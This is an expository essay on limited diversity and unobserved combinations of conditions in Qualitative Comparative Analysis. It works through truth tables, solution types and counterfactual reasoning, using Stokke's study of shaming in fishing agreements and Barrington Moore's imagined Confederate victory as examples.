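# Limited diversity and unobserved combinations of conditions in comparative inference

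## Why some combinations of conditions are never observed

Researchers who want to know what causes revolutions, poverty or generous pensions can rarely run experiments, so they compare cases such as countries, protest movements or individual people. Each case has several features that might matter, and the comparison works best when the cases cover every possible combination of those features, which they almost never do. Social scientists call this shortage limited diversity. The term comes from Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA), a method that the American sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987. QCA treats each case as a combination of features and uses Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", to work out which combinations go with a given result.

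Two features are enough to show the trouble. Ragin and Sonnett (2004), in *Between Complexity and Parsimony*, invent 19 countries and ask why some of them have generous welfare states. Strong unions might matter, and so might strong left parties. In QCA each of these features is a condition, and the generous welfare state is the outcome. A truth table gives one row to each possible combination of conditions:

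| Strong unions (U) | Strong left parties (L) | Generous welfare state (G) | Number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 6 |
| yes | no | no | 8 |
| no | no | no | 5 |
| no | yes | ? | 0 |

Of the 19 countries, the six with generous welfare states all have strong left parties and strong unions. None of the other 13 has strong left parties. Strong left parties alone may therefore explain generous welfare states, or it may take strong left parties and strong unions together. Both explanations fit all 19 countries.

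Only a country with strong left parties and weak unions could show whether left parties are enough by themselves to produce a generous welfare state or need strong unions as well. The table has no such country. QCA's term for a combination with no observed cases is "logical remainder".

### What the empty row does to the formulas

A condition is sufficient if the outcome occurs whenever the condition is present, and necessary if the outcome never occurs without it. Rubinson and Ragin (2025) give HIV as an example in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*. Infection is necessary for AIDS but not sufficient, because fewer and fewer infected people develop the disease now that treatment has improved. Among the 19 countries, strong left parties are both necessary and sufficient for a generous welfare state. Strong unions are necessary but not sufficient, because eight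 countries have them without a generous welfare state.

Two of those findings conflict when applied to a country with strong left parties and weak unions, a combination missing from the table. If left parties are sufficient for a generous welfare state, such a country must have one, but if unions are necessary, it cannot. Both findings are true of every country in the table, but observing a country with this combination would disprove at least one of them.

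QCA puts such findings into short formulas. A capital letter means that a condition is present and a small letter that it is absent. Letters written together mean "and", a plus sign means "or", and the arrow means "is sufficient for". The cautious way to analyse the table is to leave the empty row out altogether, which gives the conservative solution, also called the complex solution:

LU → G

For countries without a generous welfare state, the two observed rows give

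lU + lu → g

These two rows have the same outcome and differ only in union strength. So where left parties are weak, union strength makes no difference, and the formula shortens to l → g. QCA does all its shortening by finding two rows that have the same outcome but differ in only one condition, and removing that condition.

The parsimonious solution goes further, because it lets an empty row take whichever outcome makes the formula shorter. Suppose that countries with strong left parties and weak unions would have generous welfare states. Then LU + Lu → G, the unions drop out, and the result is

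L → G

The shorter formula therefore depends on a simplifying assumption about a kind of country that no one has observed. Ragin and Sonnett expect many researchers to find this assumption implausible, since every generous welfare state in the table has strong unions. They grade such assumptions from easy to difficult.

They use the empty row again to explain the absence of a generous welfare state, this time assigning it the opposite outcome. This gives lU + lu + Lu → g, which reduces to l + u → g. Together, the two results imply that a country with strong left parties and weak unions would both have a generous welfare state and lack one. The algebra doesn't prevent this contradiction because they derive the formulas for G and g separately.

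The contradiction is avoidable in this table. The observed rows already give l → g, which is shorter than l + u → g, so a researcher who used the empty row only to shorten a formula would have left it out of the second calculation. The resulting formulas, L → G and l → g, do not conflict. In tables with more conditions, however, some empty rows can shorten both formulas, and the same rule then leads to the contradiction.

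Glaesser (2022), in *Limited diversity and QCA solution types*, thinks the conservative solution still involves an assumption, because a researcher who chooses it assumes that none of the missing combinations would have the outcome. The formula doesn't need that assumption. LU → G means only that countries with both conditions have generous welfare states, and it leaves the empty row open. It becomes a claim that left parties need unions only when someone reads it as the full explanation of generous welfare states, as people tend to do in practice.

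Ragin and Sonnett describe social scientists' current choice between the two explanations as a matter of taste. Quantitative researchers would pick left parties alone, because that one variable accounts for every country. An ordinary regression also fills the empty cell for them by assuming that left parties have the same effect with or without unions. Researchers who study a few countries closely would pick the combination, because they usually find causes that work together. Neither preference is evidence about what would happen in a country with left parties but no unions.

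### How quickly the rows multiply

Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows, because every existing row splits into one with the new condition and one without it, but the number of cases stays the same. With k conditions there are 2^k rows, so two conditions give 4 rows, four give 16, six give 64 and ten give 1,024.

Adding conditions left more combinations unobserved when Rubinson and Ragin analysed interview data on 39 Mexican women. US authorities had caught the women after an unauthorised border crossing and sent them back, and Rubinson and Ragin ask which of them intended to try again. They began with four conditions: schooling, employment, experience of earlier crossings, and ties to the United States. The women represented 10 of the 16 possible combinations. Only one combination was consistently associated with an intention to cross again, and it accounted for a small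 share of the women who had that intention. Rubinson and Ragin therefore added two more conditions, whether the last journey had been short and whether bandits had accosted the woman on the way. The same 39 women represented 23 of the 64 combinations now possible, so the number of unobserved combinations rose from 6 to 41.

Even that count is generous, since 13 of the 23 filled rows contain only one woman. Schneider and Wagemann (2012), in *Limited diversity and logical remainders*, define a remainder as a row without enough evidence for a test of sufficiency, so a row that contains a case can still be a remainder. The researcher decides how much evidence is enough. Rubinson and Ragin accepted one woman per row, but a minimum of two would have left them with 10 usable rows out of 64.

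### Why a row stays empty

The simplest reason is that there are too few cases to fill every combination. Thirty-nine women cannot fill 64 rows, and Glaesser points out that a small sample can leave gaps even when the conditions are unrelated. Chance might even explain the empty fourth row in the welfare-state table. Fourteen of its countries have strong unions and six have strong left parties. If the two were unrelated, a random distribution with those totals would leave that row empty about one time in nine, which is too often to rule out chance.

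Glaesser also suggests that this row may be empty because union movements come first and left parties grow out of them, so weak unions would have prevented strong left parties from forming. If so, adding more countries of the same sort would not help, because the process that produces the cases never produces the missing combination.

Weaker ties of this kind are common in social data. Educated parents tend to be in higher occupational classes, partly because better jobs require the education, so few families are high on one and low on the other. Ragin makes the same point about inequality in general in *The Limitations of Net-Effects Thinking*, where he notes that high test scores tend to go with better-off families, better schools and better neighbourhoods. History can also limit which combinations occur. Spain and Portugal colonised almost all of South America, as Ragin and Sonnett note,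 so researchers studying that region have very few cases without Iberian colonisation to use for comparison.

Ties like these often make a combination rare but not impossible. A researcher who looks for the unusual cases, such as highly educated parents in low-class jobs, may do better than one who draws a bigger random sample. But this requires an explanation of why the row is empty, and that explanation can be wrong. The idea that strong left parties cannot arise without strong unions is a causal claim, and Glaesser warns that countries ruled out by such a claim may exist. A researcher who trusts the claim too readily will stop looking for the cases that could disprove it.

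Some rows are empty because the combination is logically impossible. The stock example in the QCA literature is the pregnant man. Glaesser adds a person with a vocational qualification but no school qualification, in a system where vocational training admits only people who finished school. This second combination is impossible only while the admission rule lasts, and a study of another country or decade might well find such people. A truly impossible combination has no missing outcome to guess at. A conservative formula may still specify men who are not pregnant where "men" would do, a result Glaesser calls "correct but silly".

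### Why large samples do not cure it

Large surveys also leave many rows empty or nearly empty, so small numbers of cases are not the main cause. Ragin and Sonnett cite two examples. In an earlier analysis by Ragin of 758 people and five conditions, 13 of the 32 rows held 96.7% of the people, about 25 people were scattered over another 11 rows, and eight rows were empty. An even spread would have put almost 24 people in each row. In Sonnett's study of musical taste, which had 1,606 respondents and 64 rows, 90% of the respondents fell in 22 rows.

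Some much smaller studies fill nearly as many rows. *The Three Phases of Comparative Research Using QCA*, a set of teaching slides, contains a truth table of 53 protest groups, again with five conditions, and the groups fill 20 of the 32 rows. Ragin's survey had fourteen times as many cases but filled only four more rows. The slides also include a table of 36 linguistic minorities in Western Europe, which fill 13 of 16 rows, whereas the 39 women in the border study filled 10 of 16. The comparison is rough because the subjects are very different, but how strongly the conditions are correlated seems to matter at least as much as the number of cases.

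The most extreme figures come from Ragin's study of how Black men in the United States avoid poverty. It uses eight conditions, which make 256 possible combinations, but only 55 of these contain anybody, and 11 contain 70% of the men. Ragin also set aside every combination with fewer than ten men, which left 17 for the analysis.

Some of these rows are empty because of how Ragin defined the conditions. Parental income, test scores and schooling each appear as two conditions, one for "high" and one for "low". No one can be both high and low on the same measure, so more than half of the 256 rows could never contain a case. The men therefore fill 55 of 108 possible rows, or about half, which is a much larger share than 55 of 256. But only 17 of the 108 rows contain ten or more men, so Ragin's conclusion that a large number of cases does not remedy limited diversity still holds.

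These gaps hinder John Stuart Mill's method of difference (1843), which needs two cases that are alike in everything except one condition. In the welfare-state table, testing whether left parties need unions would require comparing a country that has both strong left parties and strong unions with one that has only strong left parties, and the table has no country of the second kind. To test the argument that the Nordic welfare states arose from the combination of social homogeneity, corporatist institutions (organised bargaining between the state, employers and unions), strong left parties and strong unions, a researcher would want four countries that closely resemble the Nordic ones, each lacking a different one of the four conditions. Ragin and Sonnett suspect that the one without corporatism would be very hard to find.

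## Easy and difficult counterfactuals in a study of fishing agreements

When no matching case exists, a researcher can imagine one, called a counterfactual, and argue about how it would have turned out. Every empty row of a truth table describes one. Ragin and Sonnett developed a way to decide which counterfactuals to accept and tried it on political scientist Olav Schram Stokke's study of fishing agreements. The study has only ten cases, so a reader can follow each assumption from the empty row it fills to the letter it removes from the formula.

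### Ten attempts at shaming

Countries sometimes break the fishing agreements they have joined. Their critics may respond with shaming, which means exposing a country's conduct to third parties whose opinion matters to it. Stokke (2004) compared ten such attempts, which concerned cod in the Barents Sea and the Northwest Atlantic and krill in the Southern Ocean. In five of them the country changed its behaviour, and in the other five it did not. He examined five conditions:

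- Advice (A): the critics can point to explicit recommendations from the agreement's own scientific advisers.
- Commitment (C): the country's conduct explicitly violates a conservation measure adopted under the agreement.
- Shadow of the future (S): the country needs to strike new deals under the agreement, and ignoring the criticism would put those deals at risk.
- Inconvenience (I): the change that the critics want would be inconvenient for the country.
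- Domestic reverberation (R): the government would pay a political price at home for not complying.

Inconvenience should make shaming less likely to work, and each of the other four should make it more likely. Cooper and Glaesser (2016), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*, print Stokke's truth table with the number of attempts in each row. Here Y stands for successful shaming:

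| Combination | A | C | S | I | R | Success (Y) | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| AcSIR | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| ACSir | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Acsir | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | 2 |
| ACSIr | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 1 |
| AcsIR | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| AcsIr | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | 1 |
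| acsIr | no | no | no | yes | no | no | 2 |

Five conditions make 32 possible combinations, each a row in the truth table. The attempts fill only eight rows, leaving 24 empty, and six of the eight contain a single attempt. Scientific advice supported all five successful attempts, and the change was inconvenient in all five failures.

### Adding a helpful condition or taking one away

Ragin and Sonnett explain their distinction with four invented conditions, A, B, C and D, which have nothing to do with fishing. Existing theory holds that the presence of each one favours the outcome Y. A researcher knows many cases with A, B and C but without D, and they all have the outcome. The researcher suspects that the absence of D played no part in this, but no case has all four conditions. If such a case existed and also had the outcome, D would drop out:

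ABCd + ABCD → Y, which shortens to ABC → Y

This is an easy counterfactual because the original combination already produces the outcome, and researchers think the added condition favours it. If A, B and C are enough on their own, adding D should not prevent the outcome.

Now suppose that the known cases have all four conditions, and that nobody has seen A, B and C without D. A researcher who thinks D is superfluous has to assume that ABCd would also lead to Y. The same algebra again gives ABC → Y, but this time the assumption removes a condition that theory links to the outcome, which makes it a difficult counterfactual. Ragin and Sonnett allow difficult counterfactuals but want a detailed argument and evidence for each. They note that researchers who supplied these have sometimes made theoretical advances.

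Whether an assumption is easy or difficult depends on a directional expectation, which the truth table does not contain. This is a prior belief about whether the presence or the absence of a condition favours the outcome. A researcher who expected D to hinder Y would swap the labels "easy" and "difficult". For this reason Ragin and Sonnett treat easy and difficult as the ends of a continuum and place each assumption on it according to what social scientists know at the time, so new research can change an assumption's position.

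*The Logical Minimization*, a chapter of a software manual, gives an extreme example of a difficult counterfactual. A researcher studying large city fires might list five or six conditions, including the presence of air, and many of the empty rows would then lack air. Assuming a fire in those rows would shorten the formula, but the assumption is absurd because it contradicts what is known about combustion. Successful shaming without scientific advice is also a difficult counterfactual, because it too removes a helpful condition. But less is known about shaming than about combustion, so this assumption is only doubtful.

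### From eight rows to three formulas

The conservative solution uses the observed successes alone. ACSIR and AcSIR differ only in commitment, so C drops out and leaves ASIR. The two remaining successes differ from each other, and from every other success, in at least two conditions. No further shortening is possible:

ASIR + ACSir + Acsir → Y

The formula is accurate, but it is an odd explanation because its last term includes the absence of a broken commitment, of any need for future deals and of any political damage at home. None of these absences is a plausible reason for a country to give in.

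For the parsimonious solution, the software may assume success in any empty row that helps to shorten the formula. Every observed failure was inconvenient, so no observed row stands in the way of assuming that shaming always works when the change is convenient. If all 14 empty rows with i are successes, then A, C, S and R make no difference there and only i remains. Likewise no observed failure combines S with R. Assuming success in the two remaining rows that have both, aCSIR and acSIR, removes A and I from ASIR. The result is

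i + SR → Y

It cannot lose another letter. S alone would cover ACSIr and R alone would cover AcsIR, and both of those attempts failed.

On this account, shaming works when compliance is convenient, or when the country needs future deals and its government would suffer politically at home. Ragin and Sonnett don't find this account unreasonable, but they object that it leaves out scientific advice, which was present in every successful case. A researcher who knew the cases would notice that pattern, and so would a campaigner planning the next attempt.

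Cooper and Glaesser mention that another formula, i + CR + cS, also fits all eight rows and has no redundant part. The standard software does not return it because it has three terms instead of two. It would require success in 20 empty rows, the 16 that i + SR also requires and four more.

To reach the intermediate solution, Ragin and Sonnett go back to the conservative formula and ask of each term which letters they can remove. They keep any letter that also appears in the matching part of the parsimonious solution. Of the others, they remove only those that directional expectations give no reason to keep:

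| Conservative term | Kept because the parsimonious term has it | Kept because it should help | Removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIR | S, R | A | I | ASR |
| ACSir | i | A, C, S | r | ACSi |
| Acsir | i | A | c, s, r | Ai |

Inconvenience is dropped from ASIR because it gives a country no reason to comply. If shaming worked when the change was inconvenient, it should also have worked when the change was easy. The small r is dropped from the other two terms because a government that gave in without facing trouble at home would presumably also have given in if it had faced trouble. The c and s are also dropped from Acsir, since an explicit violation or a need for new deals could only have put more pressure on the country. Advice stays in all three terms because removing it would mean assuming that shaming works without something that helps it.

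The three results give ASR + ACSi + Ai → Y. Any attempt that fits ACSi also fits Ai, so ACSi is redundant, and the intermediate solution is

Ai + ASR → Y

Shaming works if scientific advice supports it and either the change is convenient, or the country needs future deals and its government would suffer politically at home. Stokke reached the same formula another way. He first checked whether any condition was present in every success. Scientific advice (A) was, so he put it back into both parts of the parsimonious solution.

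Each of the three solutions covers every attempt that the previous one covers. An attempt that fits ASIR also fits ASR, and one that fits ASR also fits SR. Similarly, an attempt that fits either ACSir or Acsir also fits Ai, and one that fits Ai also fits i. Removing a letter widens a term because the term then applies whether that condition is present or absent.

Several formulas can lie between the two extremes, so this nesting doesn't settle which to choose. In another invented example from Ragin and Sonnett, the conservative solution is ABc and the parsimonious solution is A. Both AB and Ac lie in between, and each needs assumptions about two empty rows. Dropping c to get AB assumes that the outcome would still occur if C were present, while dropping B to get Ac assumes that it would still occur if B were absent. Ragin and Sonnett choose AB because, in theory, the presence of B and the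 presence of C both help produce the outcome.

Comparisons between observed cases support the conditions that come from the parsimonious solution. AcSIR succeeded and AcsIR failed, and the two differ only in the shadow of the future. ACSIR succeeded and ACSIr failed, and they differ only in domestic reverberation. Two more pairs differ only in inconvenience, and in both, the change followed when it was convenient and not when it was inconvenient. These are the matched cases that Mill's method of difference requires. No such pair supports advice, because the only two observed rows that differ in advice alone are AcsIr and acsIr, and shaming failed in both. The A in the intermediate solution therefore rests on an expectation and on its presence in every success. This helps to explain why one camp of methodologists gives a causal reading only to the parsimonious solution. *Choosing a QCA solution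 in multi-method impact evaluation* (2022) reports that the dispute over this leaves evaluators with inconsistent guidance.

### Sixteen assumptions, ten of them without advice

A count of the rows shows how much each formula assumes:

| Solution | Rows covered | Observed successes | Empty rows assumed to succeed | Of these, rows without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: ASIR + ACSir + Acsir | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
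| Intermediate: Ai + ASR | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Parsimonious: i + SR | 20 | 4 | 16 | 10 |

The remaining eight empty rows play no part in any of the three.

The six easy assumptions all start from one observed combination, Acsir, in which advice and convenience were enough for success on two occasions. Adding commitment, the shadow of the future and domestic reverberation to it, separately or together, gives seven further combinations. Stokke observed one of these, ACSir, once, and it succeeded. The other six are the empty rows that the intermediate solution fills. Among convenient changes, only that one attempt tests whether a successful combination still works when helpful conditions are added.

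Schneider and Wagemann list all 16 unobserved rows in which the parsimonious solution assumes that shaming would succeed, and they point out that ten of these rows lack advice, which was present in every observed success. The change is convenient in eight of the ten, and the other two are aCSIR and acSIR.

Leaving out the ten rows does not show that shaming would fail in them. In acsir, for example, the only favourable condition is that the change is convenient. Its conditions are less favourable than those of Acsir, which succeeded, and more favourable than those of acsIr, which failed, so the directional expectations are compatible with either outcome. They are also compatible with either outcome in the other nine rows, because no observed failure had conditions at least as favourable as theirs.

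The observed cases also provide little evidence about shaming without advice. Cooper, Glaesser and Thomson (2014), in *Schneider and Wagemann's proposed Enhanced Standard Analysis for Ragin's Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, point out that only one of the 16 possible rows without advice has any cases. It contains two failed attempts, both inconvenient for the country and with no other condition in their favour. The same combination also failed with advice. If advice made no difference, two attempts picked at random from Stokke's ten would still both be failures more than one time in five. Cooper and colleagues can imagine a successful attempt in which other factors make up for the lack of scientific backing. The intermediate solution is therefore better evidence that certain combinations including advice are sufficient for success than that advice is necessary.

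### Conditions that might change direction

Directional expectations fit poorly with the idea behind QCA. TASO's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, a briefing from a British centre for evidence on higher education, gives as one of the method's premises that a cause can have different effects depending on what accompanies it. Yet in the software described by Cooper and colleagues, the user enters one direction for each condition, specifying whether it contributes when present, when absent, or possibly either way. *ThSQCA* (2026) documents a recent QCA package in which the user still enters a single value for each condition. A user who treats domestic reverberation as helpful must therefore treat it as helpful in every row, whatever the other conditions are.

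An expectation rules out only a reversal, in which a condition that usually helps turns a success into a failure. The condition may still do nothing in some settings, so the conflict is smaller than it first looks. In Stokke's table, reverberation made no difference when the country had broken no explicit commitment and needed no future deals, as AcsIr and AcsIR both failed. When the country had broken such a commitment and did need future deals, adding reverberation changed the outcome from failure (ACSIr) to success (ACSIR). Its effect depended on context, but it never turned a success into a failure.

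Stokke's table contains seven pairs of rows that differ in just one condition, and none of them shows a reversal. This is mildly reassuring, but all six easy assumptions concern changes that are convenient for the country, and none of the pairs tests commitment, the shadow of the future or reverberation when the change is convenient. Reverberation never occurs together with a convenient change in the table, although four of the six assumed successes combine them.

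Research on other kinds of shaming gives some reason for concern. Snyder (2019) argues in *Backlash against human rights shaming* that such shaming is likely to provoke anger and resistance, especially when cultural outsiders appear to condemn local practices. But in survey experiments about the Paris climate agreement, Tingley and Tomz found in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* that foreign criticism increased Americans' support for compliance, though the effect varied with the target's behaviour. It is unclear whether either finding applies to disputes over cod quotas.

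Stokke's definition offers some protection because it counts reverberation as the political harm a government suffers for not complying, which excludes public anger at the foreign critics. But the same publicity could make both defiance and appearing to give in to foreigners more damaging. A government that would have quietly made a convenient change might then refuse to make it during a public row. The ten cases do not rule this out.

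Suppose a researcher takes the worry seriously and gives reverberation no direction. The small r can then no longer drop out of the terms with a convenient change, and the same procedure gives

Air + ASR → Y

The number of assumed successes falls from six to four. Advice and convenience are now enough only if the government faces no political damage at home or the country needs future deals. Dropping one expectation adds a condition to one of the two paths, even though the observed cases are the same.

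*QCA with R* reports that its package has added "conjunctural directional expectations" since the book's first edition. These apply to combinations of conditions, so a researcher could, for instance, expect reverberation to help only where the country also needs future deals. This answers the objection in principle, but it requires knowledge of how conditions work together, and a row is often empty because nobody has had the chance to observe its conditions together.

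### Stating the assumptions openly

Ragin and Sonnett's main defence is that QCA makes its counterfactuals explicit, both easy and difficult, so others can dispute them. They point out that ordinary statistical studies rely on imaginary cases too. When a researcher concludes that strong left parties make welfare states more generous, other things being equal, the conclusion implies something about an imaginary United States that has a strong left party but is otherwise identical in every relevant respect. The researcher need never mention this case. *The Logical Minimization* adds that with one or two explanatory variables, a reader can see on a graph where a regression is predicting without data, but with five or six this is much harder to see.

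Stokke's table allows the kind of challenge that Ragin and Sonnett have in mind. A reader who thinks shaming can work without scientific advice can identify the ten rows in dispute, and one who doubts the effect of domestic reverberation can drop that expectation and recalculate.

This advantage depends on what researchers print. The formula i + SR does not show the 16 rows behind it, so a reader who sees only the formula cannot tell that advice was dropped by assumption. The formula also takes little thought to produce. In the package that *ThSQCA* describes, the conservative solution is the default, changing one setting gives the parsimonious solution, and a short string of numbers adds the directional expectations. These numbers record which way the researcher expects each condition to work, but not the reasons for expecting it.

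Ragin and Sonnett defend most of their expectations about shaming in a sentence or so, with words such as "surely" and "no doubt", and cite no research on shaming apart from Stokke's study. That is enough for most of the expectations, which are plausible, but the one about domestic reverberation needs more support because four of the six easy assumptions place reverberation in a setting where Stokke never observed it.

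## The imagined Confederate victory in the American Civil War

Software picked most of the imaginary cases behind the fishing formulas because they made a formula shorter. Historians and sociologists were imagining cases long before that, usually one at a time and to defend an explanation. Ragin and Sonnett mention an example from the American sociologist Barrington Moore, who wanted to know why some countries entered the industrial age as democracies and others as dictatorships. In *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Moore (1966) argued that democracy required a revolutionary break with the past, and he counted the American Civil War as one. To support this argument, he imagined a United States in which the slaveholding South had won.

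### What Moore imagined

Moore first had to decide what the war had changed. Industry grew fast after the war, which the historian Charles Beard called the Second American Revolution, although Beard thought the main economic results would have come without any fighting. Moore doubts that slavery obstructed industry as such, because industrial capitalism doesn't require democracy. Germany and Japan had the first without the second before 1945. He argues that slavery obstructed democracy, because Southern society ranked people by birth while the North and the West were committed to equal opportunity.

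He then asks what would have happened if the plantation system had established itself in the West by the mid-nineteenth century and surrounded the Northeast. In his view, the country would have had an economy of great estates, a dominant aristocracy hostile to democracy, and merchants and manufacturers too weak and dependent to push for it. He compares this with Russia at the time. He thinks a radical uprising or a long semi-reactionary dictatorship would have been far more likely than a firmly rooted democracy.

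Ragin and Sonnett summarise Moore's counterfactual as a United States in which the South won the Civil War. Moore introduces the passage by referring to a Southern victory, but the change he describes happens about ten years before the war and involves no battle. The two versions have different consequences.

### The row that the imagined country fills

Moore did not draw a truth table, and he considered more than two conditions. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, cites Moore's list of five main conditions for democracy as an example of "loading up" an explanation. When every condition on such a list is present wherever the outcome occurs, we cannot tell from those cases which conditions mattered.

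A simplified table with two conditions is enough to show what Moore's imaginary case does:

| Revolutionary break (R) | Strong, independent business class (M) | Lasting democracy (D) | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | England, France, United States |
| yes | no | no | Russia after 1917 |
| no | no | no | Germany and Japan before 1945 |
| no | yes | ? | none |

The three democracies give RM → D. If a country with a strong business class but no revolutionary break (rM) would also have become a democracy, then RM + rM → D, which simplifies to M → D, and the break drops out of the explanation. This is a difficult counterfactual because it removes a condition that Moore thinks favours democracy. Moore assumes instead that such a country would not have become a democracy, so the break stays in the explanation.

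Schneider and Rohlfing (2014), in *Case studies nested in fuzzy-set QCA on sufficiency*, show that this contrast is general. Researchers shorten a QCA formula by assuming that a condition makes no difference. A researcher who studies a single case usually wants to show that a condition did make a difference, and so argues that the outcome would not have occurred without it. In Schneider and Rohlfing's invented example, the conservative solution contains three of the four conditions. To call all three causes, a researcher has to argue that the outcome would be absent from six empty rows, two for each condition.

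Like the conservative formula for welfare states, RM → D assumes no outcome for the empty row, but the claim that democracy needed a revolutionary break does assume one. Schneider and Rohlfing see no contradiction between the two kinds of assumption, provided that the researcher settles on one formula. The researcher should remove conditions that make no difference and stop shortening the formula on reaching one that does.

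Moore's table contains a real matching case for the business class, because Russia after 1917 had a revolution without a strong business class and did not become a democracy. For the revolutionary break, the only matching case is the imagined Confederate victory.

### Weber and the Battle of Marathon

Moore gives his imaginary case a single paragraph and thinks the point too obvious to need more. Others had already asked what such an argument must contain. In *Objective Possibility and Adequate Causation in Historical Explanation*, an essay many scholars date to 1905, the German sociologist Weber (1906) argued that historians cannot judge an event's importance without asking what would have happened otherwise. He took much of his theory from Johannes von Kries, a physiologist who also wrote about probability. Heidelberger (2010), in *From Mill via Von Kries to Max Weber*, quotes Weber as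 "almost embarrassed" by how much he was "plundering" von Kries.

Weber's main example is the Battle of Marathon, in which the Athenians defeated a Persian army in 490 BC. The historian Eduard Meyer believed that a Persian victory could have led to a Greek culture dominated by priests and oracles, instead of the independent Greece that produced drama and historical writing. Weber breaks this judgement into facts about the situation, such as the mysteries and oracles that Greece already had, and general rules about how people tend to act. The Persians ruled through national religions where they could, as they did among the Jews, so they might well have done the same in Greece.

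Weber calls an imagined result objectively possible if the facts and the rules together could have produced it. This differs from saying that a train has possibly left because we don't know whether it has. Objective possibility also comes in degrees, although Weber thinks nobody can put numbers on them. He contrasts two shots that set off street fighting in Berlin in March 1848 with Bismarck's decision to go to war in 1866. According to Meyer, Berlin was so tense that any accident would have started the fighting, so the shots hardly mattered. Without Bismarck's decision, events would very probably have gone another way.

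Moore's claim meets this standard fairly well. He has facts about the situation, including the planters' 1860 programme, which called for federal enforcement of slavery and opposed high protective tariffs and a national banking system. He also has a rule, that landowners who depend on forced labour obstruct democracy, and an example, Russia, where something like his imagined society existed. These make a planter-dominated dictatorship objectively possible, but they don't show whether the Civil War was more like Bismarck's decision or the shots in Berlin, because slavery might have ended and the North might have come to dominate the country in some other way.

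### Whether one thing can change alone

Fearon adds a requirement from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, cotenability, which means that the imagined change must be compatible with everything the argument holds fixed. His main illustration concerns the First World War. Stephen Van Evera argued that European leaders in 1914 greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first, and that without this belief the conflict between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small. Scott Sagan replied that countries with purely defensive armies might have been unable to protect their allies, which could have led to other wars. If Sagan is right, removing the belief would also have changed other conditions in 1914.

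Fearon holds that a critic has to say what else would have changed along with the imagined change and how that would have affected the outcome. He does not count it as an objection that the imagined change could never have happened.

A critic can argue that the country Moore imagines after a Confederate victory belongs in the same row of the table as Germany and Japan, with neither condition present. Plantations could have taken over the West only if far fewer free farmers had settled there, and Moore himself groups the West with the North as a society committed to equal opportunity. The imagined country also has a weak and dependent business class. The row that Moore needs to fill therefore stays empty.

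In Moore's scenario, plantations surround the Northeast by about 1850, which weakens the business class before anyone could have won or lost a civil war. This timing makes it harder to defend his argument by saying that causes always work by changing other things, and that the missing break would have prevented democracy by weakening the business class. His paragraph is a better argument that powerful planters would have prevented democracy than that removing them required a war.

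### Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin give a longer list of criteria in the introduction to *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A good counterfactual should specify clearly what changes and what follows. Its assumptions should be compatible with one another, as Fearon requires, and it should rewrite as little history as possible. It should also agree with established theory and known statistical patterns, and have further implications that researchers can check against real events.

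Moore is unclear about which Southern victory he means and what counts as democracy. If democracy requires equal political rights for Black Americans, the United States still fell short when he wrote, a century after the war, and its place in the first row of the table is doubtful. If elections among white men are enough, the country was already a democracy before the war, alongside slavery, and needed no break to become one. His argument works best for a definition in between, a democracy that had at least stopped enforcing slavery.

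The rule that a counterfactual should change as little history as possible favours imagining a Confederate victory on the battlefield. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) distinguishes "plausible world" counterfactuals, such as a failed assassination that might have succeeded, from "miracle" counterfactuals, which require no explanation of how the imagined world came about. A few more Union defeats would be close to a plausible world counterfactual. A West full of plantations by 1850 would have required decades of different settlement, and Moore does not explain how that could have happened.

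But a Confederate victory on the battlefield doesn't fully support Moore's claim. The Confederacy was fighting for independence, so its victory would most likely have produced two countries. Moore thought one political unit could not satisfy both societies, and he believed the problem would have been much simpler if the South had been a distant colony, though at the expense of its Black population. By that reasoning, the North might well have remained a democracy after losing the war. The Confederacy, with slavery intact, would not have been one by his standard. This easily imagined outcome therefore supports his claim for only half of the old United States. Supporting it for the whole country would require changing far more of the history.

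Moore's theory is plausible but not independent of the claim it is meant to support. Fearon wants the general principles behind a counterfactual to be distinct from the hypothesis under test, but Moore's principle, that a dominant landed class and a weak business class lead away from democracy, is one of the main ideas of *Social Origins*. The book also explains the war through social classes, and *No bourgeois mass party, no democracy* (2008) objects that such accounts say little about party politics.

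The statistical evidence is weak, and Moore's choice of cases partly shaped it. Germany, Japan and Russia fit his expectations, but they are only three countries, and he did not treat them as independent cases. He wrote that the German and Japanese route would scarcely have been possible if England had not modernised first. He also concentrated on large powers and left out smaller countries such as Canada, Australia and Sweden, which became lasting democracies without a comparable revolution or civil war. If these countries had strong business classes, as seems reasonable, they belong in the row that looked empty, and they suggest the opposite answer to his. He could reply that Canada and Australia inherited institutions from England after its own revolution, and that none of the three had anything like the Southern planters. That reply would save his claim, but only for countries where a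 powerful landed class stands in the way.

Researchers can check this narrower claim, which implies that democracy should have suffered where planters regained power. In the South it did. Moore describes how sharecropping restored the planters' control over labour, how violence helped re-establish white supremacy, and how the last federal troops left under the bargain that settled the disputed election of 1876. These events fit his principle, but they also fit an explanation based more on racism than on landownership. The national government continued to hold competitive elections, so planter rule in one region was compatible with limited democracy in the country as a whole.

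### What records of real events can add

Documents can show how close a country came to taking another course, though they cannot describe the country that would have resulted. Fearon discusses Alfred Stepan's study of Brazil's 1964 military coup. President João Goulart had alienated many officers and middle-class supporters by proposing major reforms and turning to the left for backing. Yet twelve days after he announced the reforms, there was still no coalition able to overthrow him. Then sailors and junior officers mutinied. Goulart treated them leniently, and senior officers, who saw a threat to military discipline, rallied behind a coup.

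Stepan concludes that Goulart might have prevented the coup by responding differently to the mutiny. He cites evidence that the military was divided beforehand and mostly did not want to govern directly. He also relies on the general rule that plotters wait until they expect enough support. Fearon finds this only partly persuasive. If no civilian president could have governed for long in such a deadlock, a coup might have come later whatever Goulart did about the mutiny. The records cover the days before his decision, so they do not show whether a coup would have come in the months or years after a different one.

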